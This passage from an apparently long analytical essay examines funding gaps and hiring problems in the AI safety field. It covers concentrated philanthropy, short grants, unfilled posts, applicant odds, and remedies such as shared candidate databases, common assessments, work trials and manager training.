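Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might have a funding gap, though he didn't discuss particular groups. The group may want money from other donors, which is scarcer, so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient. It may have a worthwhile use for more money, but not one as good as Coefficient's other options. Coefficient may have funded the group recently and have no time to look again, or may not have reached its request yet. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had already funded nearly all of the five groups, most of them within the past year.

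A field can have unspent money and underfunded groups at the same time. Suppose ten groups each need $5 million, and donors have $100 million to give. One donor has $90 million of it but will support only six of the groups. Those six need $30 million, which leaves the large donor with $60 million unspent. The other four need $20 million, but the remaining donors have only $10 million. If the first six raise a third of their budgets from those smaller donors, to avoid depending on one funder, they will use up that $10 million and the other four will get nothing.

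AI safety is at risk of this because Coefficient supplies so much of its money. Żurek writes that Coefficient has to consider its reputation and therefore doesn't fund some entire categories of projects. Hazell adds that grantmakers sometimes can't support work they believe in because their donors don't want to fund it.

Political advocacy may be one of the neglected areas. Some people in the field say American groups that lobby for new laws are very short of money, while research charities have plenty. Tax rules may contribute, since American donors can't deduct gifts to organisations set up mainly to lobby. One large exception is Public First Action, which received $40 million from Anthropic.

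Small groups and groups outside the main countries are also harder to fund. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post pointed out that legal and administrative work rises with the number of grants rather than their size, and that grants to individuals or to recipients abroad can need extra work. If each grant costs $10,000 to arrange, that adds 20% to the cost of a $50,000 grant but only 0.2% to the cost of a $5 million one. A funder with little staff time will therefore prefer large grants to established organisations, even if a small group in another country could hire a good researcher for much less.

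### Why short grants discourage permanent jobs

An organisation that has money this year may still not hire if its future income is uncertain. GiveWell hoped that recruits would stay for years, so it cared more about knowing its income for the next several years than about its current cash. It valued a donation it was sure would continue far more than one that might not.

Suppose a new employee takes up ten hours a week of senior colleagues' time for six months, then saves them ten hours a week. The second six months only make up for the first, so if the grant ends after a year and the employee has to leave, the senior staff have saved no time overall. A grant that pays for three one-year jobs would therefore save them no time, while the same money would save them 1,040 hours if it paid for one three-year job.

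Nobody appears to have published how long AI safety grants usually last. But Hazell lists shortening a grant, or making its second half depend on the results of the first, among the ways a grantmaker can improve a proposal. This limits what the funder loses if a project fails, but it leaves the employer unsure whether it can pay the second half of a salary. And because Coefficient doesn't have enough staff to review every group's needs every few months, a group may have to wait to find out whether it can keep an employee.

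Large promises don't solve this if nobody knows when the money will come. A charity can't offer a permanent job based on a pledge that a founder can revoke, or on shares that may lose value before anyone sells them. The director of Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Many had relied on Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's main backers, before he went to prison for fraud.

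## Do employers act as if they were short of people?

Employers who can't get enough staff usually raise pay, train people who nearly fit and make offers quickly. Many AI safety employers instead run long searches, and some hire nobody even when they have the money. Sceptics conclude that these employers have enough people, and that "shortage" only means they would like someone even better.

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, posted on the EA Forum in February, Nick (2026) argued that when an organisation has money but its staff hardly grows, it starts to look as if it doesn't need anyone. Every job on the 80,000 Hours board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. Some of the organisations had plenty of money, so Nick asked why they didn't create more jobs, pay their few senior staff a little less and hire more researchers, or use contractors and small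 grants.

Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, gave two reasons why applicants and employers see the market so differently. Applicants with excellent credentials often don't fit, because many jobs need a particular set of skills and a lot of context. A problem can also need more people than the organisations working on it can absorb, because a growing team is very hard to manage and coordinate.

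Nick thought the first reason described any competitive market. An employer with 300 good applicants will choose the one who can start with the least supervision over one who would be great after two months' training. During the pandemic, technology companies hired less polished people and trained them because they needed staff. If organisations can't absorb more people, as the second reason holds, they are short of managers, and the money should go into management and training.

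A large number of applicants explains why employers are choosy about the posts they fill, but not why posts stay empty. An employer that simply wanted the best of 300 applicants would hire that person. If it hires nobody, either none of the 300 could do the job well enough or the employer is asking for more than the job needs. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because they never see how the rejected applicants would have done.

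The comparison with pandemic hiring is also weaker than it looks. Large companies can take more risks on each hire, as another commenter said of Google. Several that grew quickly in 2020 and 2021 soon cut tens of thousands of jobs. Some AI safety teams have also grown just as fast, including Anthropic's alignment science team and Coefficient's technical grantmakers.

Nick's claim about managers is stronger, and Barnes partly concedes it in the second reason. A forum commenter had already observed in 2018 that an organisation that calls itself funding-constrained can use more money immediately, but one that calls itself talent-constrained may have no use for the talent available.

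### Pay and training

Some jobs in the field pay very well by charity standards. In January 2026 Coefficient advertised for an AI communications officer at $163,600 to $216,700, according to *EA Organization Updates* (2026). In the same list, the Against Malaria Foundation offered £28,000 to £35,000 for a junior operations manager. 80,000 Hours (2026) offered £112,000 to £130,000 in London for someone to run its database of candidates. Coefficient's top figure for this non-technical job is slightly above $210,000, the bottom of the median range for technical jobs on Hannay's board.

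A shortage should make pay *rise*, though, especially for the scarcest jobs, and these single advertisements can't show whether it has. No public data seem to track AI safety salaries over time or compare them with industry pay for the same work. What little is known about relative pay favours the sceptics, because leaders seem to be scarcer than researchers but are often paid no better. A high salary can also attract many applicants by itself, so good pay helps to explain the rejections whether or not there is a shortage.

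The evidence from training is mixed. The field expects to put more than 2,000 people through fellowships in a year, so it is clearly willing to train newcomers. But most of them will train for research, and junior openings seem to be scarce. A single employer may sensibly avoid training someone a rival can then hire, but donors who pay for fellowships benefit wherever the person ends up. If these donors believe the field mainly lacks managers and generalists, they have been slow to act on it.

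### Posts that stay empty

Some of the longest searches seem to be for leaders. Żurek had heard of a few organisations that struggled for a long time to find one. She adds in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that outsiders can miss such a gap, because a researcher may take the job out of duty.

A long vacancy fits both views, because an employer will search for months if suitable people are rare or if it keeps turning them down. A slow hiring process is harder to explain by a shortage. If the few strong candidates tend to get several offers, as 80,000 Hours believes, an employer competing for them ought to hurry, because an eight-month process gives them plenty of time to accept another job.

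Inexperience may explain some of the delay. Eight accounts in *New talent is coming to AI safety* described interviewers who were still learning how to assess the work they were hiring for, and some relied heavily on questions written by AI. Five people from other industries described advertisements that combined several distinct jobs into one post, based on whatever the organisation had left undone. Suppose a post has three unrelated requirements and one applicant in ten meets each. Only one in a thousand will meet all three, so even the organisation with 670 applicants would probably find nobody. The employer would be right that no suitable person had applied, but it could have found people for each part of the job separately.

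Hiring rounds that end without a hire are just as ambiguous. CEA made no offer for one of its seven core roles in 2021–22, but there is no such count for AI safety as a whole. One advocate for senior candidates complained that employers seldom recommend their runners-up to other employers, and that some hiring managers had become wary of all senior outsiders after a bad experience with one. A critic replied that employers were right to learn from those experiences, and that although some runners-up had narrowly missed and deserved a recommendation, others would fit badly anywhere in the field. The critic took the number of rounds that had closed without a hire as proof that the field desperately needed more talent, while the advocate thought it meant employers were wasting the talent they had.

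The best figures on repeated advertisements come from animal advocacy. In the comments on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, a staff member at Animal Advocacy Careers said the organization had published 3,000 jobs from 2021 to 2024. Employers had re-advertised 18% of the roughly 380 "high-impact" jobs (about 68) and 2.5% of the rest (about 66).

The difference in rates is good evidence that some jobs are much harder to fill than others, but weaker evidence about why. It suggests a shortage of particular skills, because the rates should have been closer if employers were equally choosy about every post. However, the charity defined "high-impact" partly by whether a job needed skills already known to be scarce, and partly by funding from one of two large donors. Organisations with secure funding may be more able to afford a second search.

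In the same discussion, a commenter who hires researchers said there were tens or hundreds of people they would be keen to take on, but that it was much harder to find someone who could develop and carry out a research strategy alone. This employer has no shortage of candidates for jobs that don't require that ability and will reject people it likes, but it might hire nearly everyone who was good enough to work that independently. This is the mismatch that economists describe, and it means that a single answer for all employers would be misleading.

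### How much better is the first choice?

Long searches make more sense if the best candidate is far better than the second-best. In the 2024 survey of leaders in effective altruism, the median respondent valued the gap between first and second choice at $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. The averages were higher, about $89,000 and $455,000. A commenter who cited these figures added that a quicker search might have produced only the tenth choice, who could be much worse still.

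Another commenter calculated that the gap was about a third of the first choice's value. If so, an employer would be almost as happy with its first choice working about two thirds of the time, at full salary, as with its second choice working full time. The commenter doubted this, especially for junior posts, because leaders had seen their first choice at work but could only imagine how the second would have done, and they probably trusted their selection process too much. Even the SAT, a carefully designed American college entrance test, can't reliably identify the best student in a large group of good ones. If an employer ran the same hiring round five times with different questions, it might choose three or four different people.

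Research on ordinary hiring supports the doubt. Suppose 100 applicants' abilities follow a bell curve, and the employer selects with a validity of 0.61, about what six common methods achieve together. On average, the top scorer will be only about 0.22 standard deviations better than the runner-up. For that difference to be worth $50,000, one standard deviation of ability would have to be worth about $230,000, or about $1 million for a senior post. That could be true of some research or leadership jobs, but it is hard to believe of most communications or events jobs, where Ball, who wrote the post, thought long searches made least sense.

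By leaders' figures, the second choice for a post is worth about two thirds as much as the first. Even if they are right, that gap justifies a careful search but not leaving the post empty. If the first choice turns down the offer, an employer that was short of people would usually hire the second.

### What a recent hire is worth

Sceptics also find it odd that organisations say they would give up large donations to keep a recent hire but don't hire many more people. In 2017, for example, leaders said they would give up $1 million to keep a senior hire, yet the organisations surveyed in 2017 and 2018 hired only about 30 to 50 people in a year and rejected others who looked qualified.

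80,000 Hours explained in 2018 that the figures describe people who have already worked out well. The employer has already paid to find and train them and has learned to trust them. It will have to do the same for a future hire, who may still not work out.

Suppose a successful senior hire is worth $1 million. Finding and training each hire takes $200,000 of senior staff's time, half of hires succeed, and each failure does $300,000 of damage. On average, a search is worth half of $1 million, minus half of $300,000, minus $200,000, or $150,000. If the senior staff could achieve more by spending that time on something else, the organisation shouldn't advertise, even though it would pay $1 million to keep a successful senior hire it already has.

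The answers also depend on what the organisation could do with more money. An organisation that gets only 25 cents of value from an extra dollar will give up $1 million in donations for someone whose work is worth $250,000. And one that limits its growth to three new people a year will care a great deal about who they are, but still reject the fourth-best applicant.

A commenter objected that this defence undermines the figures' original purpose of helping people choose between working for these organisations and earning money to donate to them, because every hidden cost of hiring is another reason to donate. 80,000 Hours replied that about half of those costs have already been incurred by the time a candidate has an offer, and that using donations to hire new staff incurs the same costs. The commenter answered that organisations could spend the money on higher salaries or grants to others.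 The person who wrote the survey question had asked about past hires because leaders could judge them more reliably, but conceded that this had probably been a mistake.

An organisation could therefore give high valuations whether it is short of people, choosy or not planning to hire. The valuations would be better evidence of a shortage if leaders had estimated the value of their *next* hire, after accounting for the cost of finding that person.

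### Do recruitment messages mislead applicants?

Many rejected applicants say they feel misled as well as disappointed. In the February thread, one commenter compared the field to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city but runs out after 50 customers. Hearing that the tacos are delicious won't comfort the people who drove across town for them. Another commenter, who has small children and little time for applications, asked whether employers could fill their posts with recent graduates of elite colleges, because if so there was no point in applying. Ball warned that repeated calls to join a movement that can't absorb the people it attracts could start to look like a pyramid scheme. She knew someone who had worked at a leading organisation for eight years and was now competing with newcomers for a job.

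Messages to potential applicants can be hard to reconcile with what employers want. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, published in September, Barnes (2025) told a newsletter audience of over 500,000 that "You don't need 10+ years or a niche skill set to meaningfully contribute". Yet the people those managers struggled to find included some with niche skills, such as Mandarin speakers. Five months later, Barnes explained the rejections by saying that jobs often need a lot of context and a particular set of skills. Both statements may be true of different jobs, but a reader of the newsletter would have expected better odds of being hired. The newsletter mentioned more than 300 open roles but not the number of applicants for any of them.

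One defence is that discouraging messages put off the wrong people. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff told Ball that people find it very hard to judge their own fit, and that women and people from ethnic minorities are more likely to rule themselves out. Another commenter doubted that anyone could describe the odds honestly without losing some of the rare people organisations need. Ball, a woman from an ethnic minority, thought applicants could be trusted to decide for themselves.

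The other defence is that a bigger pool produces a better hire. It does, but the gains shrink as the pool grows. With the same bell curve and validity of 0.61, the person hired from 30 applicants will be about 1.2 standard deviations better than the average applicant, and the person hired from 300 about 1.8. If the 270 extra people each spend four hours applying, they spend 1,080 hours in total. On leaders' own valuations, the improvement is worth about $480 per extra hour for a senior post and just over $100 for a junior one. If leaders overestimate the gap between candidates fourfold, the junior figure falls to about $27.

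This assumes that the extra applicants are as good as the first 30. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and found that the number of weaker candidates had grown since 2024. But the board had supplied about a fifth of the top candidates at the 45 organisations that gave usable answers. 80,000 Hours also says that about half of the people hired in searches it assisted had never been in its headhunting database. Wide advertising evidently reaches people whom employers want and wouldn't otherwise have found.

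So the defence may well justify inviting many people to apply, at least for senior jobs, but it doesn't justify leaving out the odds of being hired. The employer and its cause get the better hire, while the unsuccessful applicants bear most of the burden. Applicants can't decide whether applying is worthwhile without knowing roughly how many others will apply. A commenter suggested in 2018 that organisations publish the number of applicants per place and advise people not to quit their jobs to apply. Animal Advocacy Careers still reports shortages of particular skills, but it accepts that there aren't enough high-impact jobs for all the talented people who want one, and now also encourages them to donate or work in policy.

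## What could turn more rejected applicants into hires?

Publishing the odds would save some people a wasted application, but it wouldn't get anyone a job. In the earlier example, employers with ten senior and ten junior posts left six senior posts empty and rejected 990 people. If they got better at choosing juniors, they would hire ten better juniors but no more people. Teaching six of the 990 to do the senior work would fill those posts, and the new seniors could supervise more juniors. Most of the remedies people are trying only change who gets hired, though that can still be worthwhile.

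### Passing on near misses

MATS ended its summer 2026 selection with 63 people on the waiting list. Other employers might want some of them but have no easy way to find out who they are. In *Someone needs to fix talent in AI safety please* (2026), a recruiter for Frame, a programme for people who communicate about AI safety, complains that getting applicants' names from another organisation takes far too long, even when the applicants have agreed to share them. The applicants must then apply to Frame and answer some of the same basic questions again.

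Several organisations keep lists of candidates. High Impact Professionals' *Talent Directory for EA Hiring Managers/Recruiters and Job Seekers* announced a directory of about 600 people, which employers can filter by years of experience or number of staff managed. These filters should help employers fill senior posts if the directory includes suitable people. But *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* names about ten separate pools, so a thorough employer has many places to look.

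80,000 Hours has a much bigger pool, with more than 16,000 candidates. De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that its headhunters ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026 and have helped place more than 40 people since 2025. Even if 40 placements all came from that quarter, nearly four in five searches would have ended without one. Some of those searches may still lead to a hire, but having a large pool of candidates doesn't fill most posts quickly.

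Kairos is now building Talent Commons, a shared database of applicants and programme participants, and testing it with MATS and Constellation. Employers could search the results of many programmes and hiring rounds at once. Kairos also hopes to use it for a common application to research programmes. Kairos has not yet published figures on hires.

Candidates have to agree to all this, and someone with a job may not want other employers to know they are looking. Żurek points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many application forms already include a consent box, which employers could use more. 80,000 Hours has advertised on the careers site Escape the City for someone to increase the number of "shareable" candidates, which suggests that the charity can't pass on everyone it knows about. Kairos will let candidates see everything on their profiles and leave at any time. This helps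 keep a bad assessment from following them around the field, but assessors may write less frankly if candidates can read what they write.

Employers also want different things. Żurek gives the example of Astra and MATS, which look similar but may have different admission criteria. She suggests that people who nearly got into one programme could go straight to an interview at another. This would save them an application form, but if the second programme fills its places anyway, each person it accepts this way displaces someone else. More people get in overall only if a place would otherwise have stayed empty, as at the few governance fellowships that took fewer people than they had room for.

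An employer has little reason to do this work, because it gains nothing directly by recommending its runner-up and may lose someone it hoped to hire next time. Making referrals part of somebody's job would help. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager* job advertisement lists expanding a referral pipeline as a possible first-year project.

### One assessment for many employers

One professional in the 2026 interviews suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellows (PMF) programme, which recruited people with recent advanced degrees into the US government. All applicants took the same assessment, and federal agencies could then appoint any of the finalists to a paid two-year fellowship, which could lead to a permanent job.

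The Presidential Management Fellows Program, run by the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), averaged 5,635 applicants and 429 finalists a year from 2017 to 2021, or 7.6%, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the 2017 Presidential Management Fellows Program Application Process Redesign* (2022). Later classes were larger. OPM's *U.S. Office of Personnel Management Announces Finalists for Class of 2023* (2023) reports 850 finalists from more than 10,000 applicants, and OPM (2024) reports 825 from more than 7,000.

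A common assessment can save a great deal of time. If 1,000 people each send 20 applications that take four hours apiece, they spend 80,000 hours in total. If they all take one eight-hour assessment instead, they spend 8,000. But a common assessment wouldn't create more jobs, and becoming a PMF finalist didn't guarantee one. Finalists could see openings on a PMF Program website, but they still had to find an agency that would appoint them. PMF Stories, an anonymous website that praises the programme, says about 87% of participants later moved into permanent or fixed-term federal posts. That figure excludes finalists whom no agency appointed.

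When many employers use the same test, its faults also affect applicants to all of them. In 2021, white people made up 62.4% of PMF applicants and 79.0% of finalists, while Black people made up 16.6% of applicants and 2.8% of finalists. White applicants were therefore about seven and a half times as likely as Black applicants to become finalists. An internal analysis of the 2017 to 2019 results found that the critical thinking test contributed most to the racial gaps. The Inspector General found that the programme had not properly examined the differences in pass rates, though such differences don't prove that a test is unfair.

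In 2017, OPM also replaced a five-hour assessment in Washington with unsupervised online tests and an essay. That was easier for people who lived far away, but today many applicants could have an AI model write the essay.

Some agencies left the common system, including the State Department in 2017. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, describes an OPM study of 16 agencies. Between 2014 and 2021, ten of them reduced their use of Pathways, the group of early-career programmes that included PMF, while the agencies' use of their own direct-hire powers rose by 230%. OPM thought direct hiring was more useful to agencies that needed people quickly or wanted experienced ones. AI safety employers often say they want to hire quickly and want experienced people, and they have no government to keep them in a common system.

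President Trump began to close PMF in February 2025 with an order to shrink the federal bureaucracy, so its closure is not evidence that the assessment failed. A test shared by AI safety employers would probably work best if it covered skills that most of them want, such as clear writing and analysis, and left each employer to judge the rest.

### Watching people work

Some people interviewed for MATS wanted to observe candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship. Others suggested four-week work trials, which they thought could screen four to five times as many people, though the candidates would produce less research. Only about three such trials fit into three months, so each supervisor would also have to watch more people at once to screen that many.

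Suppose one candidate in five is suitable. If mentors supervise 30 people for three months and judge 95% of them correctly, they will recommend about seven, of whom nearly six are suitable. If they instead give 135 people a four-week trial and judge only 80% correctly, they will recommend about 43, of whom half are suitable. Mentors find almost four times as many suitable people with the short trials, but an employer that fears a bad hire won't want to hire at random from a group that is half unsuitable. It could give those 43 people a longer trial, or hire them for work where mistakes do little harm.

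Observing applicants for longer is expensive. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial guide, lists a stipend of $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for computing, which comes to roughly $125,000 per fellow. Anthropic also gets the fellows' research, but if 40% of them then join the company, as in the first cohort, it spends about $300,000 per hire, which few charities could afford.

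Paid contracts are cheaper, at least for work employers can specify. A commenter on the account by Marais, the freelance web designer, suggested short projects such as writing a communications strategy or reviewing legal templates. The employer would get something useful even if it didn't want to keep the person, and the candidate would have work to show others. Contracts could also add a little paid work, since some organisations may have money for a small project but not a permanent post.

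Another commenter proposed hiring someone "reasonably good" for three months instead of spending three months on recruitment. If half of such people work out, an employer will average one failed trial, so the person who stays will start after about three months, the same as with a search. If three quarters work out, the average delay falls to one month. But a trial takes more supervision than a search, so trials suit an events job better than independent research. Trials also fail if employers keep replacing one temporary worker with another. Marais had heard of people being exploited because they felt they had to work for free before anyone would pay them.

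### Evaluations that other employers can use

A trial at one organisation helps other organisations only if they learn how it went. The people interviewed for MATS wanted each fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from a known AI safety researcher, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. An employer could then compare fellows from different mentors without phoning each mentor.

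Getting mentors to use the scale in the same way is difficult. MATS's existing ratings seem to reflect mostly a single general impression of each fellow, and mentors who want their fellows to find work have a reason to rate them generously. Specific questions might help, such as how often the fellow needed help to choose the next experiment, or how they compared with the last five people the mentor supervised. In Pallais's experiment, detailed comments helped freelancers who were already established, but nobody appears to have tested whether such evaluations lead employers to hire more fellows.

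### Telling people why they were rejected

Seven people in the 2026 interviews saw better feedback as a major opportunity. Many candidates get little or no feedback, so they can't tell whether they lack a skill, described themselves badly or applied at the wrong time. Spending five minutes writing to each of 500 people would take an employer about 42 hours. At least one organisation has instead tried sending the same general feedback to everyone rejected at a given stage, which takes hardly any longer for 500 people than for 50.

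Żurek suggests telling applicants when they met the standard but were rejected only for lack of places, and including a list of similar programmes. MATS could easily do this for its waiting list, since it already knows who they are. Detailed reasons for a rejection are less reliable. If an employer can barely distinguish its top ten applicants, it may give the runner-up a reason that another interviewer would have disagreed with, and the runner-up may spend months correcting a fault that didn't matter.

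Feedback can increase hires when an employer will fill an empty post with anyone who meets its hiring bar. In a fellowship with 120 places, if feedback improves every applicant equally, the same 120 people get in. If someone has little chance of being accepted, honest feedback may still help them stop applying and use their time better.

### Training people to manage

Training more managers can add jobs, because it lets organisations supervise more juniors. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes a workshop series for new managers in AI safety, who typically get no training. The organiser, Joe Hajj, interviewed more than ten managers and built the course around the problems they described. Kairos also plans to hire research managers to support SPAR's less experienced mentors.

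Hajj was one of 27 generalists in the first Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation ran in Berkeley. The residency gives real responsibility to people without a track record in AI safety, so that employers can see how they handle it. One resident was chief of staff for a new organisation and spent most of the time recruiting for it. Another did recruiting and strategy at METR, and others organised events or supported university groups. Two ran a workshop to help experienced professionals enter the field.

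Kairos and Constellation hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time one within twelve months. The programme ended in late August 2026, so nobody can fully judge this before August 2027. Kairos calls the first cohort successful but has not published how many residents have found work. Even if nearly all do, the residency will have helped only a small share of applicants, because it rejected almost everyone who applied. *On Revolutionary Love in AI Safety* (2026) describes a BlueDot event in May where the panel explained how badly the field needed generalists, while some people the residency had just rejected vented their frustration in the chat. Gen Stream, a shorter London programme for junior generalists, may help a few more.

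Training programmes can also attract applicants faster than they add places. SPAR has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over, and it expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round. But applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, so its acceptance rate will probably be about 9% or 10%, roughly half the rate in autumn 2025.

Kairos has identified about 80 people who got full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. It believes that many of them entered the field mainly because of Kairos. Even if that is true, the number of hires the programmes added depends on how many of those jobs employers would otherwise have given to someone else. If employers would have filled 60 of the 80 jobs anyway, Kairos added 20 hires and improved the quality of some of the other 60.

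### Helping people start organisations

New organisations create jobs, and existing ones can too when they get a large grant. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, now has 12, and wants 18 by the end of the year. Coefficient Giving has given it $50 million for the next two years. One commenter warned that Kairos was expanding in too many new directions at once and should be ready to dismiss people if it grew too fast.

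Kairos plans to open an incubator, Kairos Labs, in early 2027 to give founders practical help and advice on strategy. Several incubators already exist, including Catalyze and Halcyon, but Kairos thinks they leave a gap for non-technical projects. Żurek reports that about 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. She guesses that people start a few dozen organisations a year at most, and that perhaps only a few have much effect. No incubator seems to have published whether it has too few good founders or more than it can support.

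Founders usually need credibility to get into an incubator or win a grant. In AI safety they mostly get it through research, so the same programmes that reject aspiring employees also reject many possible founders. Kairos wants its own founders to be highly committed and to know the field well, so most experienced outsiders will benefit only if these founders later hire them. A founder with a new team to manage may be even less willing than an established employer to risk hiring someone they don't know.
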